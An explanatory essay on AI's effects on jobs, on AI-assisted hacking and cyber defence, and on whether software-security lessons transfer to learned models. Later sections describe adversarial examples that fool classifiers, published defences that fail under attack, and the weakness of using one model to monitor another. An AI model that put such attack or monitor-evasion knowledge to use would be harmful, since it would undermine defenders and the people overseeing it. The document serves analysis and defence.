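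In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing plus human review costs less than a person's wage. They suppose that AI's computing efficiency rises by 50% and that founders need 25% less effort to start a project. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by about 4.6% and recover after about three years. If it is spread over seven years, roughly matching AI's adoption so far, paid hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent.

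The size of the dip depends on two assumptions, which the table varies:

| How quickly existing products can expand their sales | Sudden gain | Spread over 2 years | Spread over 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.46% | 1.91% | 0.59% |
| Closing a fifth of the gap each year (main case) | 4.58% | 1.09% | 0.23% |
| Instantly | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The sudden dip occurs because firms can adopt AI immediately but can't immediately sell more. AI saves 4.75% of hours, output at existing firms stays the same, and hiring to develop new products adds back only 0.17 percentage points. If sales could expand at once, cheaper products would attract enough customers to replace almost all the lost work. When the gain is gradual, sales and new products have time to grow while AI is still taking over tasks.

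The headline comparison also favours the slow case because the model gives founders their full 25% saving on the first day, even when efficiency improves over seven years. Job creation therefore picks up before most of the job losses occur, which probably makes the dip smaller than if both changes were gradual.

In the main case, paid hours are 0.32% higher after 15 years, but this small gain depends heavily on the cheaper start-ups. When Esposito and Zhang simulated the efficiency gain without them, in the version where sales expand instantly, hours were 0.03% lower after 15 years. The result also depends on how much extra leisure people take when they are richer, and ranges from about half a percent lower to 2.4% higher.

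The model also assumes that every task AI does still needs a fixed amount of human review, equal to a fifth of the original work. The software company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its code review to machines. If people in the model stopped reviewing AI's work, AI would save more labour, so the dip could be deeper.

Esposito and Zhang compared the model with job flows in 72 American industries up to early 2026 and found no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. This result is evidence against a sudden loss of 4.6% of hours, but they acknowledge that it is equally consistent with a slow change and with no effect.

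### Evidence since ChatGPT

The strongest sign of an effect comes from young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, overall employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable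 gap.

Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why new workers are the most affected.

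But they also found reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause. Without adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The graduate adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since graduates do much of the work that AI is good at. A similar gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

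The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

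That date is hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of the year. David Deming, one of the economists behind the survey of AI use at work, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work is the cause, and a New York Fed analysis found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. But remote work can't easily explain the whole ADP gap, because adjusting for it alone leaves 15 of the 18 points.

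Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other working-age people before the pandemic, and that the gap widened from early 2021. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and takes this as evidence against AI as the cause. A weak job market could explain why young people in general are struggling, but not why those in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind others of the same age.

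In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official employment records, and compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who did and didn't adopt chatbots. According to Esposito and Zhang, Humlum and Vestergaard's latest estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption.

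Comparing users with non-users tests AI's effects more directly than comparing occupations. But both findings could be right, because the Danish result on pay and hours concerns people who already had jobs, while the American gap comes from people whom firms didn't hire. The Danish workers also reported saving only about 3% of their time, so a large change in their pay or hours would have been surprising.

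Even if AI caused the entire American gap, the effect would barely show in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them started out in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs would be about 1% of all employment in the sample. Current data therefore fit both the start of serious displacement and a few bad years for young graduates that AI did little to cause.

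### If AI can learn the new tasks too

Reinstatement requires new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, favour capital instead, and then set these aside. That was reasonable for most of history, because people got new work first by learning it faster than anyone could design a machine to do it. When telephone exchanges opened, a person could learn to run a switchboard in weeks, while engineers needed decades to automate it.

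Their formula shows why this delay is important. Suppose new tasks appear at a constant rate of n a year, as a share of all tasks, and people keep each one for T years before capital takes it over. Then:

N − I = n × T

If 1% of tasks are new each year and people keep each one for 60 years, people do 60% of all tasks. If AI can learn a new task after 20 years, people's share eventually falls to 20%, even if many new job titles appear. The share would stay at 60% only if new tasks appeared three times as fast.

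Losing the new tasks would not by itself make pay collapse. Between 1987 and 2017, the creation of new tasks for workers, called reinstatement, added 0.35 percentage points a year to the growth of America's wage bill per person. Without it, all else equal, the wage bill per person would still have grown by about 1% a year. Pay would be in much more danger if AI rapidly took over existing tasks, and a system that could learn new work quickly could probably learn much existing work too.

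People could also keep work that AI can do. Computing power is limited, and firms will use it where it saves the most money, which leaves other tasks for people. This usual argument from comparative advantage is sound, but it shows only that people will have something useful to do. If computing becomes very cheap, people may have to accept very low wages to compete with it.

Physical and personal work gives a firmer reason to expect jobs to remain. Kishtainy notes that AI would have to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort toddlers before it could take over completely. People may also prefer a human teacher or nurse even when a machine is as good. The number of these jobs and their wages would depend on the share of income people chose to spend on such work.

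AI has already created some new work for people. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that one company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to write and check training material for AI systems. That is a small number of workers compared with national employment, and much of their work is teaching AI to do what they can do.

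## What does the history of computer security suggest about AI misuse and regulation?

A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers as soon as a suitable tool appears, without redesigning an office or waiting for a regulator. Slow adoption of AI therefore doesn't protect the hospital, though it does give workers time to retrain. For this reason, people who forecast AI misuse often look to the long contest between those who break into computers and those who secure them, rather than to the history of factories.

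### Finding a flaw and repairing it everywhere

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data or take over a computer. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a fix, and get the owner of every affected computer to install it. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero day" if the software's developers and users don't yet know about it. Even a known flaw stays dangerous on every computer that lacks the fix.

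The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars often measure the balance by how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to win. If a state needs $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, stress that the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the opponents. AI could therefore favour the defenders of a large software company while favouring the attackers of a rural hospital.

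*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and doubts that it is useful to ask whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because policymakers should push the balance towards defence in either case. That is reasonable advice for policymakers, but anyone forecasting how much harm AI will do still needs to ask which side is ahead.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a program named after the student who wrote it, began copying itself from computer to computer on the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 machines. It spread through two flaws in widely used software and through weak passwords. According to the agency that audits the US government for Congress (GAO, 1989), the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers, or one in ten, within hours and clogged them by copying itself over and over. Experts, mostly at universities,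 removed it from most sites within two days.

The worm apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO concluded that with a few changes it could have done a great deal. The outcome was mild partly because of how the worm's author chose to write it, so it is poor evidence of how much damage the next attack would do.

GAO's findings on repair are more useful to a forecaster. Each site looked after its own computers and nobody was responsible for the security of the whole internet, so people struggled to pass on warnings and distribute fixes. Software vendors were sometimes slow to repair known flaws, and some sites neglected to install fixes or didn't know how. In the following months, intruders broke into several more systems through a known flaw. In one case the vendor hadn't supplied the fix, and in another the site had received it but not installed it.

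After the worm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had started the network that grew into the internet, formed the Computer Emergency Response Team. APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* describes its purpose as giving internet users a focal point for security concerns. This is a hopeful precedent because one incident led to a lasting institution. But a response centre can only warn and advise people, and it can't install fixes on their computers. The worm's victims also had computer scientists on site, which a small hospital today does not.

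### How bug-finding tools came to serve defenders

Programmers have long used software to search for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones crash it. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each possible path. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that these tools have searched for years at a scale no person could match, and that anyone could download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools. Defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

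Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society probably won't need drastic controls to cope with language models that find software flaws, just as it didn't need them for fuzzers. The reason in both cases would be that defenders can use the same tool as attackers, with better access. They don't claim that earlier changes were painless. When internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

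The comparison between fuzzers and language models is imperfect, though, because fuzzers didn't replace skilled people. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that people testing by hand still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. The tools could run far more tests than a person could, but a shortage of skilled people still limited both attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research finding that job openings at Conti, a ransomware gang, demanded considerable knowledge and training. This plausibly suggests that Conti would have attacked more organisations if it had had more staff. A language model that can do the skilled part of the work would remove this limit.

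### Better tools can help attackers first

A weak attacker can often beat a much stronger defender. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) explains why with an imaginary product that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has ten million hours and finds about 10,000. (Anderson wrote 100,000, but his own figures give 10,000.) Even so, there is only a 1% chance that Brian's bugs include the one Paddy found.

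Anderson saw some ways out of this trap. A new compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Developers could also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, although he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely.

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides get better at searching. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's effort, measured by how many flaws each can expect to find. The expected number of zero days for the attacker is:

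E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

An attacker's zero days are the flaws it has found and the defender has missed, so their number is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 10, the attacker gets 9 zero days. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25, but if each finds 90 the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, and later helps the defender, who has by then found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where extra troops on both sides first help the attacker break through thinly held stretches of the front and then let the defender fill the gaps.

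The formula assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. The Morris worm is a reason to doubt this, since some sites had left known flaws unfixed. The table shows what happens to Paddy and Brian if AI multiplies the testing both can do in a year. The last column assumes that half the flaws Brian finds are still unfixed on the computers Paddy attacks.

| Testing per year, compared with Anderson's example | Flaws Paddy can use if Brian's finds all get repaired | Flaws Paddy can use if half get repaired |
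|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 |
| 100 times | 37 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | fewer than 0.1 | 500 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, Paddy does best when tools are about 100 times better, and his advantage then collapses, but if it repairs only half, better tools keep helping him. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives a similar result. Suppose there are N flaws, both sides search equally hard, and the defender repairs a share p of the flaws it finds. The attacker's total of unrepaired flaws then peaks when each side has found N/(2p) flaws. When p is one half or less, the two sides find every flaw before that total can start to fall. The optimistic long-run outcome therefore depends on defenders repairing flaws as well as finding them.

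Changing other assumptions could move the result in either direction. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. This effect could be large if attackers and defenders rely on the same few language models. But the formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. AI tools help developers write far more code, and new code brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they thought defenders would clearly win only if defenders could find most of their own flaws faster than new ones appeared.

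### Losses that fall on someone else

Anderson is better known for arguing, in the same paper, that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't suffer when it breaks. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

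The same reasoning applies when a hijacked computer harms a stranger. Anderson observed that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using the machine against Amazon. Software companies have their own reason to neglect security, because in markets where the first popular product tends to win, it is rational to release a program early and fix it later. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) adds that hospital record systems had thorough billing features for the administrators who specified them but did less to protect patients' privacy.

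AI could make searching for flaws very cheap without changing any of these incentives. A hospital might still leave known flaws unfixed if patients bear most of the loss when their records leak. If Anderson was right, a rule that made the hospital or its software supplier pay for leaks could improve security more than a better scanner would.

Not everyone who finds a flaw wants it repaired. In Anderson's example, an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Giving governments early access to powerful models therefore doesn't guarantee that the flaws they find will get fixed.

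### Attack at the speed of capability, repair at the speed of diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to focus on resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want rewards for experts who report flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. These measures help wherever an attack comes from. Restrictions on AI companies lose much of their effect once a similar model is freely available, and Kapoor and Narayanan judge that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

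They also concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work, a process that takes years and is the basis for their forecast of slow effects on jobs. Defenders do have to wait for it. A hospital has to find the money for a new security tool, check that a fix won't interrupt patient care, and have someone on staff who can install it. The slow adoption that protects its clerks' jobs therefore also delays its security fixes, and harm can arrive as soon as models are capable enough, before many organisations have protected themselves.

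To see how much this could matter, suppose one group of organisations repairs half its remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days after a fix comes out, while a slower group repairs half every 180 days.

| When attacks begin, after the fix comes out | Still vulnerable, faster group | Still vulnerable, slower group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 89% | 98% |
| 30 days | 50% | 89% |
| 90 days | 13% | 71% |

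If AI cuts the time before attacks begin from 90 days to 5, the faster group loses most of its protection. The slower group loses little, since most of its computers would have been vulnerable anyway. Many slow organisations have probably escaped attack so far because criminals had limited time and went after richer targets. The greater danger for them is that AI makes small organisations worth attacking too.

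Defenders don't always need to match an attacker's speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that they can slow things down, such as by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often work slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. But in the paper's model, small changes in relative speed can matter a great deal when an attacker has to get past several defences in turn. If there are ten defences and each catches half of the attacks that reach it, about one attack in 1,000 gets through. If attackers speed up and each defence catches only 40%, about one in 165 gets through, which is six times as many. Restoring the earlier level of safety would take four more defences that each catch 40%.

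### Giving defenders a head start

One response to the difference in speed is to let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published an early version of this idea, which was to use systems that can find new flaws to help fix them before hackers get access to such systems. Thompson (2026) reported in April that Anthropic claimed its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan consider defender-first efforts such as Project Glasswing, along with OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient.

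The hypothetical figures above suggest why. With a head start of 90 days, the faster group would have repaired seven-eighths of its vulnerable computers before attacks began, while the slower group would have repaired less than a third. The calculation is optimistic for both groups because it assumes defenders find the flaw and publish a fix on the first day.

Forecasters can judge these programmes much better by the number of fixes owners have installed than by the number of flaws a model has found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. These tests can show how quickly the danger is growing, but not how quickly hospitals repair their systems. Worrying test results would therefore not refute Kapoor and Narayanan, nor would a large number of newly discovered flaws prove them right. Their optimism would look much stronger if small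 hospitals and local agencies were closing flaws nearly as fast as large technology companies.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the obvious but important point that if defenders invest nothing, any investment gives attackers an advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little about resilience so far. Resilience would require new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president, acting alone, can restrict a few companies. This is a serious difficulty for their proposal, which depends on the administrative competence they find lacking.

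### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, grants that contests such as locks against lockpicks, or viruses against antivirus software, have normally settled into a new equilibrium. But according to Kapoor and Narayanan, he objects that AI's risks are emergent, meaning that models can acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect, possibly in many fields at once. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

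A 2021 forecast gives Thompson some support. *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2021) reproduces the conclusions of a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. The center expected defenders to see incremental advances and thought the industry was unlikely to change fundamentally without further breakthroughs. Five years later, a leading AI company was holding back a model because of its hacking skill. The forecast allowed for breakthroughs, so it wasn't exactly wrong, but a hospital that relied on it would have been poorly prepared.

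However, an unforeseen change in the balance between offence and defence is not in itself new. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence.

They also separate quantitative changes, which expand an existing form of force, from qualitative ones, which introduce a new form. A model that finds more software flaws is mostly a quantitative change, so fuzzers are a fair guide to it. If AI makes possible a kind of attack nobody has imagined, the history of fuzzers is almost no help in predicting the outcome. Much of Thompson's disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is about which kind of change AI will bring. General precautions would help in either case. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its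 records can recover from many, but not all, attacks it didn't foresee.

### Biology is a harder case

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, but the comparison with software is weaker there because nobody can send a fix to every human body the way a developer can send one to millions of computers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

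Defenders in biology therefore can't count on gaining as much from a new tool as attackers do. Fuzzers were a hopeful precedent because software defenders did gain that much. Kapoor and Narayanan have a separate reason for optimism, which is that making a weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances, whatever AI models can do. This argument is sensible, but it relies on physical obstacles, and software attacks face few of those.

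### Encryption and enriched uranium

Whether governments can control a technology may also depend on whether there is a physical obstacle to obtaining it. Kapoor and Narayanan compare two American precedents. In one, the government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. It limited exports, proposed that developers build in a back door for officials, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code for one encryption method. Court rulings and government decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

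Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had more success, but they took far more work, including an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these efforts were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. Encryption had no such constraint, since anyone who had the code could copy it. They place AI closer to encryption, because the basic methods are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict downloadable models, and perhaps paid access to closed ones.

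The encryption case is good evidence that software spreads despite controls, but weaker evidence that controls on AI would be a mistake. Encryption mostly protects people, so restricting it made them less safe, whereas an AI model that finds security flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. Americans have also accepted new state powers in response to other dangerous technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which led to more FBI surveillance.

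They don't reject all intervention either. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Testing models before release ranks low on this scale, and they accept that it could give defenders more time to prepare.

### Advanced chips as a bottleneck

People who favour stricter control can reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck in the advanced chips used to train large models. Hatz's review compares these chips with fissile material. Controlling chips could also limit someone who already has a model, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of computing power. Regulators have tried using computation as a reporting threshold. Lawfare welcomed an American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than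 10^26 operations, which was more than anyone had used at the time.

The need for chips restricts who can build the most advanced models, but this restriction weakens over time. Physics sets roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. If that requirement halved every year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, far below the reporting threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call non-proliferation brittle, since a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure that may preserve a country's lead but can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months.

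Supporters of chip controls may still think they can gain more time than that, and the length of the delay matters for slow organisations. In the hypothetical example, the slower group had 71% of its vulnerable computers left to repair after 90 days, and would have about 25% left after a year.

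## Do lessons from ordinary software apply to systems that learn?

The repair times in the hospital example assumed that someone could write a fix. That is usually true of ordinary software, and it is much of the reason programs get more reliable with age. People correct faults in the code, and the faults normally stay corrected. Expecting developers to fix AI's faults in the same way assumes that learned systems allow this kind of repair. *AI Is Not Software* gives a reason to doubt this. A video meeting also runs on a computer, but nobody can improve a bad meeting by editing source code.

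### One mistake in a program and in a model

Suppose a program has to decide whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. It compares the digits after the point as whole numbers and picks 9.11 because 11 is more than 8. That rule is right for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8, but wrong for decimals.

Language models have made the same mistake. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In the paper's tests, the model got the question wrong every time in its chat format and right every time in a simpler format.

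| | The program | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specification? | The rule for comparing decimals fits in a sentence. | Nobody wrote a rule for this task. Training adjusted the weights to fit a huge amount of text. |
| Can someone locate the fault? | A programmer can find the line that compares the digits. | Researchers have to experiment on the model's internal activity, and the fault may be spread across many parts. |
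| Does a repair stay local? | Turning 9.8 into 9.80 before comparing affects only the code that uses this function. | Further training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. |
| Do tests on some inputs tell us about others? | The same rule handles every pair, so one failure reveals a whole class of failures. | Perfect results in one format coexisted with total failure in another. |

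The example understates the problem of lacking a specification, because a question about decimals has a right answer that anyone can check. A company that wants its chatbot to be helpful without assisting a crime has no exact statement of what it wants.

Researchers can sometimes locate the fault. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* identified internal features related to decimals, including one it labels "length confusion". It also describes a repair to the model's attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the text. But the experiments changed the model's activity as it ran, not its weights. A developer would still have to make the repair permanent and check what else it affected.

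*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) was less successful with sign errors, where a model writes a plus instead of a minus. The most influential attention head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLP layers (the other main type of component), and disabling that head corrected no answers. In one model, Qwen, even a whole layer of attention did not carry the wrong sign. Knowing roughly where an error arises therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it there.

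### The security mindset

Some people accept these differences and conclude that AI developers should learn from computer security in particular, because security specialists expect systems to fail in ways nobody imagined. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), a fictional dialogue about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

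In the dialogue, Yudkowsky imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2,400 possible inputs. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would need around 10^2,291 seconds to hit one of them, far longer than the age of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one by searching deliberately. Yudkowsky concludes that the search matters more than the malice behind it. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome, including a capable AI pursuing a goal, could push a system into states its designers never considered.

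Random testing gives only limited assurance that a system is reliable. If a chatbot handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such requests. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures. The result also doesn't apply to requests designed to cause a failure.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of users' passwords, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. A programmer with a security mindset worries about the assumption that nobody will read the file. This programmer stores only a hash of each password (a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse), so a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

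Adding barriers often helps less than it seems to. If seven locks each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all seven would fail one time in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that bypasses every lock at once, the chance that all seven fail is about 1%, which is 100,000 times higher. Companies that use one language model to check another face the same problem, since models trained on similar text may miss similar errors.

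For AI, this way of thinking favours designs that are safe whether or not a forecast is right. Yudkowsky's example is a system that might improve itself overnight. Its developers could try to guess how fast it will improve, or they could make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until someone has checked it. He would also rather let a system use only methods that an operator has approved than ban the methods known to be dangerous. Both suggestions make sense even to someone who thinks sudden self-improvement is unlikely. But they work only if developers can measure improvement and enforce the limit, which is harder when nobody can read the rules the system follows.

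*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, argues that the mindset is most valuable when people build something so new that they have to invent their own best practices. Large language models are closer to this case than to a simple website, whose builder can mostly use software that others have already checked.

A security practitioner who has attacked and defended systems professionally since 2000 reaches similar conclusions in *Security Mindset*, an essay on what software failures can teach alignment researchers. One client had the same flaw in its web forms at every annual test. Each year its developers blocked the specific attack they had been shown, and a slightly different one worked at the next test. They could have removed the flaw permanently by changing how the site produced its pages. Training a chatbot to refuse a list of known bad requests risks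 repeating this mistake, and AI developers may not have an equivalent permanent fix.

The practitioner's record also shows that ordinary software sets only a modest standard for security. After years of work, the practitioner had found ways to eliminate only about 80% of the kinds of flaw in web applications, and doubts that more than a few substantial programs could go a year without someone claiming a million-dollar reward for finding a flaw. According to the essay, alignment is far harder still. That is one person's estimate, but it undermines the forecast that AI will become secure because software did.

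### Ten years of adversarial examples

Researchers have spent a decade trying to make learned systems resist deliberate attempts to cause errors. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described the results to an audience of alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An early paper had found that tiny changes to an image could cause large errors in a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories. In Carlini's example, a model correctly labels a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after changes too small for a person to notice, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

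Carlini kept finding that published defences against this problem didn't work. When he changed a single character in the code used to test one defence, which a leading security conference had accepted that year, its accuracy under attack fell to about 5%. The defences failed even though researchers can state exactly what they want, which is for the classifier to keep giving the original label, and can search for failures automatically, with mathematics much like that used in training.

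Progress also levelled off in the best work. In 2020, accuracy under attack on a standard set of images had been rising steadily, and extending the trend would have put it at roughly 90% within a few years. Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers in ten years, with very limited progress on a task that a five-year-old can do.

He expects alignment researchers to find their version of the problem harder. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise, so it is difficult to search for failures automatically or to know when a defence has succeeded. He could judge a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to judge one for a language model. When someone asked whether text might be easier to defend, since it offers far fewer possible changes than an image, he agreed that it might but worried that nobody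 would be able to tell.

Carlini's history is closer to today's AI than the history of ordinary software is, because image classifiers are also learned systems. But it covers only one research problem, and he acknowledges that the field may have made that problem too hard by assuming an attacker who can see the whole model and change any pixel. He advised choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Failure under attack is also a pessimistic guide to everyday use. If a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, it almost certainly won't misbehave by chance, but an attacker's success reveals little about how often the model would misbehave without an attack.

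The slow progress also weakens an optimistic comparison between machine learning and cryptography. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier likened research on attacking learned systems to code-breaking research in the 1990s. Researchers in both fields broke defences soon after they were published. Cryptography eventually settled down, and Schneier expected machine learning to do the same. But he also points out that machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound. If cryptography settled down because its mathematics was sound, its history is a poor basis for expecting machine learning to follow.

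### Pope and Belrose's objection

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) calls the whole comparison with computer security misleading and lists ways trained networks tolerate changes that would break an ordinary program. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can calculate how a model's weights changed when it learned a task, then add that change to another copy to give it the skill or subtract it to weaken the skill. They can join parts of different models without retraining. Doubling a model's size usually works without other adjustments, and larger models tend to be more robust.

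Small mistakes do much more damage in security software. Before hashing a password, a well-designed system adds random characters, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Adding the salt after hashing makes it nearly useless. According to Pope, people whose intuitions come from systems this brittle will expect AI to break more easily than it does.

Pope's observations count against the idea that repairs to a model can never be local. If researchers can add and subtract skills, at least some changes leave most of the model intact. But his examples concern a different kind of robustness from Carlini's. Someone who swaps two layers isn't looking for a swap that causes a particular error, whereas someone chose the alteration to Carlini's cat picture from an enormous number of possible changes because it causes an error. A network can tolerate almost any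 random alteration and still fail on inputs that someone has searched for. Pope gives good reason to doubt that AI will fail as a rocket does when one part is wrong, but this is weak evidence about how AI behaves when someone searches hard for ways to make it fail.

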